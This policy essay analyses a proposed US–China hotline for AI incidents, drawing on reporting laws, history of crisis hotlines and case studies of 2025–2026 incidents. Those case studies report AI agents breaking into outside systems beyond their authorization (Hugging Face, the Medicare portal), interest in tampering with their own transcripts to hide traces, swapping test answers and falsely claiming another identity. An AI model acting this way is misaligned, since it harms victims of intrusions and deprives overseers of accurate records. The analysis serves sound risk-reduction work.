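New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subject, and with each new state law companies have another definition of an incident to check. Congress appears to have passed no general duty for AI developers to report incidents. The nearest federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, applies to victims of cyberattacks and depends on a detailed rule from the federal cybersecurity agency. China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, also apply to the operators of affected networks.

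| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | developers of frontier models | the four cases above | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | large frontier developers | close to California's definition | 72 hours |
| US federal act of 2022 | operators of critical infrastructure | substantial cyber incidents on their own systems | 72 hours |
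| China, 2025 measures | network operators | incidents in the top three of four severity levels | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

These laws fit the channel poorly, as the hospital case shows. If the agent scrambles appointments but nobody is harmed, the developer probably doesn't have to report it to California, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a dangerous way. Even when a report is required, the 15 days allowed are far too long for a warning. The report would also go to a state office, which SB 53 allows, but does not require, to share it with the federal government.

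China's deadlines are much shorter, but they protect networks in China. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital in Chicago, the developer probably would not have to report anything, because its own network would be undamaged. So in the Shanghai case, Beijing could hear from the hospital within hours, while Washington might hear from the developer days later or never. A Chinese official who called to ask what was going on would reach an American who honestly did not know, and would find it hard to tell that answer from evasion.

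Both countries could fix this by requiring developers to report incidents to a single national office within about a day, even if no one was harmed. The main difficulty is that a developer that expects fines or lawsuits will have its lawyers review every line of a report. A useful law would therefore have to limit how courts and regulators can use early reports, and some victims would lose evidence as a result. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation could be slow and that his state could go first. California could write a better reporting rule, but it could not assure Beijing that the US military had nothing to do with an intrusion.

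Companies could warn each other directly. The American side planned to ask AI developers in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. Direct warnings could be the fastest way to stop a runaway agent, but they have the same weakness as state-level warnings, since no company can speak for its government's intentions.

### Deciding what is serious enough

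When a report arrives, an official has to decide whether it meets the trigger for alerting the other government. A low trigger gives the other side early warning of near misses and small intrusions, but it also produces many alerts. Huxiu cites CLTR, a British institute that recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems going out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Most were probably too small to interest a foreign government, and staff who received ten alerts a day would soon stop reading them closely. Every alert also reveals something about the sender's systems to a rival. A high trigger avoids both problems, but the first message may come only after people have died and the other government has begun to draw its own conclusions.

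Experts differ on which incidents should count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Officials can establish unauthorized access from logs almost at once, whereas economic harm can take weeks to add up. But Triolo's trigger would also cover an agent that read one page behind a login. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of finding common ground on major risks such as runaway agents, an example close to Triolo's.

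Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction helps in deciding who should handle a message, but it is less useful as a trigger because the sender knows whether it ordered an intrusion and the recipient does not. The recipient will therefore doubt what the message says about whether the event was deliberate.

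A trigger that combines these ideas might read as follows.

> Each government sends an alert when it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system controlled by a developer or operator on its territory has, without that government's authorization, (a) entered, altered or disabled a computer system in the other country that supports hospitals, energy, water, transport, finance, government or the armed forces; (b) caused death, serious injury or losses above an agreed sum in the other country; or (c) copied itself to computers in the other country that its developer cannot shut down. The first alert goes out within 24 hours after the developer, the operator or any government agency first has such grounds. Doubt about the cause does not extend the deadline.

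Clause (a) uses Triolo's trigger but limits it to important systems, and clause (b) uses Chan's trigger. Because of the words "without that government's authorization," neither side has to announce its own spying, which neither would do even if it had promised to. This also means that a government that orders an attack and says nothing has not broken this rule, though it may have broken others.

The clock starts when the company knows, because otherwise a government could gain time by not asking its companies questions. This makes governments answerable for firms that hide things from them, which officials in both capitals would probably resist. The two governments would also have to settle disputes about "reasonable grounds" between themselves. A joint panel could do that, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global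 governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Disagreements over the trigger would most likely wait for the next round of talks.

### Who sends the message and what goes in it

Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Technical staff can read server logs and work in shifts, and a call from them does not itself signal a crisis. Unlike a political leader, however, they cannot promise that their country's military was not involved. But reaching a leader takes time, and other governments may see a presidential call as proof that the situation is grave.

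Sisson argues that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance. Technical officers could send every first alert, and the governments could list in advance the few kinds of event that also go directly to the leaders. The governments would still have to decide whether the US Treasury, which has led for the American side, should house the desk that handles runaway software.

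At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. If an AI agent got into a military network, officers might be talking on one line and civilians on another. If their accounts differed, even because of haste, the other side could suspect deception. To prevent this, one office in each capital would have to clear both messages, which would slow communication.

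For the hospital case, a first message could look like this.

> **Alert 1, sent 3 March, 14:20 UTC**
>
> An AI agent under test at an American company left its test environment at about 02:00 UTC on 2 March and entered the appointment system of at least one hospital in Shanghai. The company noticed at 09:10 UTC today and cut off the agent's network access at 09:40. The United States government did not order or approve this activity. We do not know whether the agent changed any records or left copies of itself running. Its traffic came from the network addresses listed below. Please block them and tell us at once if you see further activity. We will send an update by 20:20 UTC, sooner if we learn more.

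The message goes out about 36 hours after the agent escaped but only about five hours after the company noticed. The sender states what it does not know, because a confident early claim that proved false would make every later message harder to believe. The message leaves out the names of the company and the model, how the agent got out, and what the test was for. Revealing the addresses does little harm, since the company can stop using them.

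The message's most sensitive content is hard to remove, because anyone who reads it learns that an American developer has an agent able to break into a hospital without help. A government that thinks it is ahead may not want to confirm such a capability. At the end of the September summit, Trump said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up." Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes, and much of the message above would qualify. But even a simple description of an event reveals more when the capability is more alarming, so governments have the most reason to delay the most important alerts.

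### Receipt, questions and closing the case

The recipient's first reply should only confirm that the message has arrived and say when to expect more. A duty officer can send that without asking anyone, but a reply that includes an opinion needs approval from above. If no reply comes, the sender cannot tell whether the line failed, the desk was empty or someone chose not to answer. This has long been a problem on other lines between China and the United States. Routine use would help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Officials who exchanged a test message every month and met a few times a year would at least know what a normal response looked like. The drills would take some staff time, and one government might cancel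 them to show displeasure.

The hardest question after an incident is whether it was really an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, doubted that either government would know how to "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

Suppose that the Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington sends a message after 80 percent of real accidents, and that it would send a false one as cover for 20 percent of its attacks. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of an accident after a message arrives is

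(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If no message arrives, the chance of an accident falls to 0.2. If Washington sent a false message with 80 percent of its attacks, an alert would leave the chance at 0.5, and Beijing would learn nothing from the channel.

The figures are invented, but two things follow from the formula. First, an alert persuades only if it contains something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the addresses that let the victim shut the intrusion down, because an attacker could easily send a bare denial. Second, as alerts become more reliable, a missing alert becomes stronger evidence of an attack. That is dangerous when a developer has not noticed what its agent did. If Washington sent alerts after only 30 percent of accidents, and false ones with 5 percent of attacks, silence would lower the probability that an incident was an accident only from 50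 to about 42 percent. Until companies detect and report their accidents quickly, both governments would be wise not to treat a missing alert as strong evidence of an attack.

The last step is to close the case. The simplest rule would let the sender close it once the agent is off and the recipient has seen no activity for a set period. A fuller rule would also require a short report on the cause. Yuyuan Tantian supports the fuller rule, arguing that without notifications there is no record of cases from which to work out how the risks are changing. But a shared archive would also list each side's weak points, and a report on the cause could expose the developer to claims from abroad. To limit these risks, the governments could state in advance that an alert is not an admission of fault, and restrict the closing report to a broad category such as "test environment connected to the internet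 by mistake".

### The channel against the four tests

The September promise is too vague to break. Neither government set an opening date, so either can keep saying it is still establishing the channel, as Bessent did more than six weeks after the summit. A trigger like the one above would change this, since both sides could recognize an agent in a hospital's computers as a reportable event even if they disagreed about smaller cases.

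Both governments will know whether the line exists and whether anyone answers it, but a withheld alert is harder to detect. A government learns of one only if the victim discovers the intrusion and traces it to the other country. American companies have published accounts of break-ins by their own agents, including one by OpenAI's into an Australian government data portal, and Beijing can read them. Washington cannot count on the same openness from Chinese companies, so it would probably take longer than Beijing to detect a withheld alert.

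A government that withholds an alert faces no stated penalty. In the gravest cases a penalty may be unnecessary, because a state that has accidentally disabled a rival's power grid has an urgent interest in explaining itself before the rival retaliates. Compliance is more doubtful when the other side has noticed nothing. Silence then protects secrets and avoids embarrassment, and the only risk is that later messages will be less credible if the truth comes out. The obvious punishment, withholding alerts in return, would leave both countries less informed. Publicly naming the failure would hurt the violator more, but it would also discourage frank messages in future.

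Nobody has yet tried the channel in a crisis. Triolo thinks it could stay useful in periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. A separate technical desk would also be more likely to stay useful than one that depends on the trade teams. The larger problem is that officials may not believe the messages they receive. In a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials might initially see only a 10 percent chance that an intrusion was an accident. The same message that raised the chance from 50 to 80 percent in calm times would then raise it to only about 31 percent. They would still think an attack more likely than not, and the message would help mainly by giving them the means to stop the intrusion themselves.

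## How the channel would have handled the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Several AI incidents since 2025 have timelines detailed enough to work out when a warning could have gone out through the channel and what it would have changed. We assume here that the sample trigger, with its deadline of 24 hours from discovery, was already in force.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability began to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over three days they ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face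 systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company came forward on 21 July.

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Washington's 24 hours to alert Beijing would have started on 20 July. The alert would have arrived by 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended and five days after the victim announced it. For at least four days, Chinese officials would have known that an AI agent had broken into an important company but not who had sent it.

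In those four days, a question would have been more useful than an alert. Beijing could have sent Washington the times and network addresses of the intrusion, and American officials could have asked the few companies with models capable of it about them. OpenAI might then have found the match a day or two sooner, which would also have helped the company, because agents were still attacking its internal network until 19 July. But Bessent has described the channel as a way to warn, and neither government has promised to investigate the other's questions.

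An earlier alert would have needed better monitoring at OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The agents' activity caused an outage in early July, but the leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At that point no foreign computer was involved, and a government is unlikely to tell its rival about a fault inside one company's network.

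Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, accepted OpenAI's explanation the day it came forward, saying he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. A foreign government would probably want evidence, which took much longer to produce. OpenAI let in researchers from METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's admission. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

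METR also found that at least a fifth of the roughly 1,200 agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts to cover their tracks, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. A government that passed on a company's logs in good faith could therefore send false details, and the recipient might mistake the errors for lies.

OpenAI and METR also published their reports in Chinese. ChinaTalk found that some Chinese commentators treated the incident as another case of dangerous American AI out of control, while others asked how Chinese organizations should protect themselves. Neither group presented the attack as an American government operation. But the victim was American, so their commentary is a poor guide to how Beijing would have reacted to the same attack on a Chinese company.

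### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November describe what followed in unusual detail. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

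| Interval | Days | Could a channel have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August, by which date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach | 54 | no |
| 12 August to 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 29 | yes, to about one day |
| 10 September to about 19 September, when the Prime Minister's office learned of it | 9 | yes, to a few hours |

So a working channel could have removed about 37 of the 92 days, most of them after OpenAI already knew about the breach. The company attributed its delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 24-hour deadline would rule out that kind of wait, but some early alerts would turn out to be wrong. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and a review that large is likely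 to produce some false leads.

The email was a fairly good alert. It described what the agent had done on the server, offered supporting evidence, and listed what OpenAI had found no evidence of, such as access to patient records. But OpenAI sent it at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and started to validate it on Monday. A desk with a duty officer would have avoided most of this delay, which is the best argument for a channel in this case.

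The main benefit of an earlier warning would have been closing a security flaw sooner. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real, so other intruders could presumably have used it during the delay. The portal held aggregate figures and no individual medical histories. A warning would have done little to prevent a misunderstanding, because Australia had not noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

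Australia's reaction also shows why a government might prefer to keep quiet. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his government set up a task force, partly to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Australia is a close American ally, and the breach involved aggregate statistics. Washington would expect a harsher response from Beijing, and an alert would reveal that an American agent had entered a Chinese government server without anyone there noticing.

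### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its systems in mid-September 2025, according to its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers had tricked its Claude model into attacking about 30 organizations, and the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that as many as four of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group, citing the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) that the company did not explain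 the attribution in any detail. China denies involvement in hacking campaigns.

If Anthropic was right, the Chinese government had good reason not to send a warning, and a trigger limited to unauthorized acts would not have required one. If Anthropic was wrong, the government probably had nothing to report.

The American government was better placed to send an alert. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, notified the organizations affected and worked with the authorities. If one of the 30 targets had been a Chinese bank, Washington would have known that someone was using an American model against it, and would have had little to lose by sending an alert. The same would be true if a criminal gang or a third country were behind the attack. Warnings about outsiders who misuse a country's AI systems may be easier to agree on than warnings about its own companies' accidents, because they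 embarrass the sender less.

The hotline could also carry accusations. In December 2025 American and Canadian agencies accused Chinese-linked hackers of infiltrating government networks. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that its accusers had made no request and presented no evidence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* (2025). In August 2026 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, complained similarly that Washington had never responded to the charge that American spies had infiltrated China's National Time Service Center, according to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*. The two governments could send such requests through the channel, but useful evidence would show the accused how investigators had detected the intrusion, and the most likely reply is another denial.

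### Incidents that crossed between the two countries

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a US or Chinese AI agent accidentally breaking into a system in the other country. OpenAI has acknowledged warning dozens of organizations around the world that its agents may have misbehaved on their websites. Daily Pakistan's *US Govt Websites targeted by OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents* (2026) names no Chinese organization among them. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that there has been none, because OpenAI took almost two months to find the Australian breach in its own records.

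The nearest Chinese case stayed mostly inside China. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents running on Tencent's servers tried more than 2,600 times to extract data from Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. Swarmchasers, an informal group of researchers, detected them. Tencent then said that it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models and that some agents had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Tencent seems to be the first major Chinese company to acknowledge such an incident, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had breached Amap's main defenses. One of the agents' tasks involved a foreign site, a cancer statistics dashboard in the Canadian province of British Columbia, according to TechRadar's *'Some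 agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026).

A foreign victim would have had trouble identifying the agents. Several told the researchers that they were Anthropic's Claude. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the researchers thought this unlikely and suspected that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those used in Anthropic's coding tool. An American hospital would have seen traffic from Hong Kong servers, sent by agents that claimed to be an American product but worked for a Chinese company that said it was testing someone else's models. Beijing could have cleared up much of this with one call to Tencent.

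The known incidents that crossed between the two countries were deliberate. On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies with the help of Artex, an AI hacking tool. Beijing denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. American officials who received a Chinese alert about an accident would therefore compare it with a long list of suspected Chinese intrusions, and would know of no previous accidents.

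### A hospital goes down, hour by hour

Suppose a company in Hangzhou leaves an agent running in a test over the weekend. The agent gets into an Ohio hospital's records system and makes a change that locks the staff out.

| Hour | In Ohio and Washington | In Hangzhou and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network. | Nobody is watching the test. |
| 3 | The records and laboratory systems fail, and the hospital turns ambulances away. | |
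| 6 | The hospital calls the FBI. | |
| 10 | Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Hong Kong and tell the White House that they suspect a Chinese attack. | An engineer notices the agent's activity and shuts it down. |
| 14 | A patient dies after a longer ambulance ride, and reporters hear about it. | The company tells the Chinese authorities. |
| 18 | Officials draw up options for retaliation. | Beijing sends its first alert. |
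| 20 | Hospital technicians start to compare the alert with their own records. | |
| 24 | The president decides whether to act. | Beijing sends an update. |

Until hour 18, the American officials have only one explanation, and it gets more convincing the longer the hospital stays down. Beijing's alert gives them another, that a company's test went wrong and nobody ordered the intrusion. The alert also lists the account the agent used and the settings it changed, so technicians may be able to restore the records in hours instead of days. The hospital can check those details before the president has to decide, which gives any adviser who wants to wait a concrete reason to do so.

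If the details match, however, this proves only that the sender knows what the agent did, which an attacker would also know. Better evidence would be the agent's original instructions, showing that its task had nothing to do with hospitals, or a call with the engineer who shut it down. American officials could still suspect that someone had edited the instructions or coached the engineer. Beijing might also unknowingly repeat a false story from a company that feared punishment. Washington has heard many Chinese denials in cases where it was sure of China's guilt, since both governments routinely reject hacking accusations.

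A doubtful message can still change the decision. Let p be the probability, in the eyes of the American officials, that the event was an accident. Let E be the cost of retaliating against an accident, and D the cost of waiting another day if it was an attack. Waiting is better when p × E is larger than (1 − p) × D, which is the same as

p > D / (D + E).

Suppose retaliating by mistake would be ten times as bad as a day's delay, so E = 10 and D = 1. The officials should then wait if they think the chance of an accident is above about 9 percent. If they start at 5 percent, they retaliate. If Beijing is four times as likely to send such a message after an accident as after an attack, the message raises their estimate to about 17 percent, and they should wait even though they still think an attack is much more likely.

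The result depends heavily on whether the danger has passed. If the agent were still spreading to other hospitals, a day's delay might do five times as much harm. With D = 5, the threshold for waiting rises to 33 percent, and the same alert is no longer enough to justify a delay. Information that helps the victim stop the agent slows retaliation because it makes waiting less harmful and the accident story a little more believable. The numbers are made up, and a president under public pressure may not weigh harms this way, but the comparison suggests that the first alert should put the means of stopping the agent before any explanation.

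The timeline also assumes that the company noticed within ten hours. If it had taken as long as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, Beijing would have had nothing to send when the president decided. Washington could instead have used the line at hour 10 to send the Hong Kong addresses and ask who was renting the servers. Beijing could have found out from the cloud company in a few hours if it wanted to. But if the event really was an attack, asking would have shown the attackers how much the investigators had found, and the FBI would probably have argued against taking that risk.

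### What a line can and cannot reduce

A hotline can mainly reduce the risk that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. It can do so when the victim has noticed the damage, the other government knows or can quickly find out what happened, and leaders have not yet decided how to respond. The Hugging Face attack would have come close to meeting these conditions if it had started in one country and hit the other. A hotline can also help warnings pass between offices faster and help technicians repair the damage, but it can do little about five other failures.

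The first is late detection. Only closer monitoring by OpenAI or the agency that runs Medicare could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded that breach.

A hotline is also of limited use when it is unclear whose agent is involved. Transluce, an AI safety research company, found suspicious agent activity on websites linked to the US Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. A foreign ministry will find it harder than American researchers do to match an agent to an American company. Identifying the tool does not show who used it, either. A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organizations defend themselves, and attackers then adopted it, according to Republic World's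 *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. As with open-weight models, Beijing might not know who was behind an intrusion.

A hotline won't reveal an incident that the sender hides, because its messages contain only what the sender chooses to disclose. China's Ministry of State Security publicly complained about slow disclosure in September 2026, when it discussed a group of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June to swap answers to test tasks. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks*, the ministry wrote that the companies involved reportedly noticed within weeks but published no specific warning, and that similar activity then appeared on another platform. Washington could cite this complaint if a Chinese company hid an incident, but it would first have to learn of the incident.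 In Tencent's case, outside researchers made the discovery.

The channel is not meant for deliberate use of AI, and Trump does not pretend that such use will stop. Asked about Chinese espionage, he told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. These operations use the same kinds of tools as the accidents do, so each new one could make the next alert about a real accident less believable.

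Some harm happens faster than officials can talk. The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that intruders using Artex had in some cases gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours. A 24-hour deadline allows eight times as long. Even if a message were sent within an hour, someone would still have to read it, believe it and reach the right hospital. Defenses already in place therefore matter more to the first victim than any call. A call can still help the next victim if it includes the addresses to block and goes to technicians who can block them without waiting for permission.

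## Crisis phone lines with Moscow and Beijing

The United States has had a crisis line with Moscow since 1963 and one with Beijing since 1998. Moscow generally used its line, and in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russian officers were still exchanging messages with Washington every two hours over a second line. Chinese officials have usually not answered American calls when tension was highest. The AI incident channel will connect Washington to Beijing, so it matters why China has responded differently from Russia.

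### A written link after the Cuban missile crisis

The American strategist Thomas Schelling proposed a direct link with Moscow in 1958, but the two governments built one only after October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought them close to nuclear war. Messages traveled slowly during the crisis. The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a messenger to take its telegrams to Western Union. Nikita Khrushchev once answered John F. Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels took too long, according to *Call Me Maybe*, Christian Ruhl's review of hotlines for Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors.

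In December 1962 the United States proposed a link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, it saw no need to list in advance every situation that would justify using the link. The AI channel also has no such list, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, the kind of emergency they had in mind, while American and Chinese officials have no shared example of an AI emergency.

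The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June. The link carried text rather than speech, which was meant to "allow time to carefully read and then respond" (quoted in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each gave the other four sets of telegraph machines to print the messages it sent. The embassies delivered the tapes used for encoding. Each government had to keep the link working and promptly deliver any message to its own leader, but neither had to reply. The first version was fragile, and in 1965 a farmer in Finland plowed through the cable. The governments later added satellite circuits, fax and email.

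### The 1967 Middle East war

The first substantive message on the Moscow hotline arrived on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the official American record, puts its arrival at 7:59 a.m. in Washington. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted the fighting to stop at once and urged the United States to use its influence on Israel. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers gathered in the White House Situation Room, translators produced an official English text, and Johnson replied at 8:57, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). He welcomed the message and said Washington was seeking an end to the fighting through the UN Security Council.

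Johnson and Kosygin had exchanged 20 messages over the hotline by the time the Six-Day War ended on 10 June 1967. FAS credits the link with preventing a possible misunderstanding of American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Both leaders spoke well of it, but Simon and Simon wrote in *The Soviet use of the Moscow–Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017) that no scholar had yet examined its role in any crisis. They found that Moscow started most of the exchanges and used the link for much more than its designers had intended. They also concluded that it was a poor channel for negotiation and worked less well when ordinary diplomacy could not keep up. An AI alert could run into the same difficulty if it arrived within an hour but officials needed days to answer the recipient's questions.

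### What routine traffic adds

Three scares in the autumn of 1983 persuaded more people in Washington and Moscow that they needed a better way to avoid accidents. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely detected five American missiles, and Moscow misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as a possible prelude to attack. Ruhl found no known use of the hotline over Able Archer.

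Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner sponsored a working group that called for round-the-clock centers to watch for nuclear incidents and discuss nuclear doctrine. Washington and Moscow agreed on a narrower version in September 1987, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988, according to FAS. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense. The centers exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, such as warnings of missile launches, along with optional "good will" notices, according to the Reagan Library (1988).

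Officers staff the American center around the clock in eight-hour shifts, and one who is qualified in Russian is always on duty. They follow written procedures for each kind of notice, according to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's *NRRC Watch Center*. The leaders have in effect approved the messages in advance, so a duty officer can send one without asking permission. Officers also test the line every two hours, so if it breaks or nobody answers, the other side knows within hours. On the hotline, a government might discover this only in the middle of a crisis.

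The staffed line was useful on 11 September 2001. A hijacked plane hit the Pentagon and cut its link to the Russian military just as Washington was putting its forces on higher alert. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

In 1995, Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry about a planned research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the officers watching for missiles. Russian forces went on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" used to order a strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, think the Russian center would have passed the notice on if it had received it. That is plausible because the center is part of the Defense Ministry, but it is a guess. Gottemoeller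 also used to head arms control at the State Department, which runs the American center.

According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's paper, between 2017 and 2022 the American center handled 12,892 notices under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, but only 26 about cybersecurity, including those exchanged with European states. New START required the notices, while governments have much more freedom to decide whether to report a cyber incident. Unless governments had a duty to report AI incidents, an AI line would probably carry mostly test messages.

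Most of the nuclear traffic stopped after Russia suspended New START in February 2023. Time reported that year that officials expected total notices from Russia to fall below 10 percent of their 2019 level. But both sides kept staffing the line and sending missile launch notices under a 1988 agreement, which Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still calls a model for risk reduction under extreme political tension. Neither side wants the other to mistake a test for an attack, so neither gains much by breaking that agreement. Moscow could, however, withhold data on its nuclear forces to press Washington to stop supporting Ukraine.

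### Calls that Beijing did not take

In April 1998 Washington and Beijing announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. The first serious test of contact between the leaders came in 1999. In February 2008, after years of American requests, the two governments agreed on a separate line between their defense ministries.

| Event | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, 1999 | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang does not take the call for several days |
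| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
| Fears in Beijing of an American attack, autumn 2020 | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart | The call goes through |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | The defense secretary and Milley try to reach their counterparts | No contact; China suspends military talks for about 15 months |
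| Chinese balloon shot down, February 2023 | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requests a call | Refused; still no call five days later |

A US Navy EP-3 spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, blamed the fighter for bumping the slower American plane in international airspace (Scoop, *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident*, 2001). The introduction to Tang's *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009), a memoir by China's foreign minister at the time, notes that the plane was listening to Chinese military communications inside China's exclusive economic zone, the band of sea where a coastal state controls the resources.

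When Blair briefed the press about 18 hours after the collision, his command still had no contact with the crew, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Diplomatic Team Seeks Contact With Navy Plane Crew* (2001). China held the 24 Americans for nearly two weeks. Ruhl writes that Washington also tried the leaders' hotline without success, and quotes Armitage's complaint that in difficult cases "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone".

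The 2022 suspension lasted longer and covered more than one incident. After Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, Beijing canceled several sets of regular military meetings and stopped talks on climate change and illegal drugs. At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks, but some contacts took longer to resume. The American commander for the Indo-Pacific did not speak to the head of China's Southern Theater Command until September 2024, about 25 months after the suspension began.

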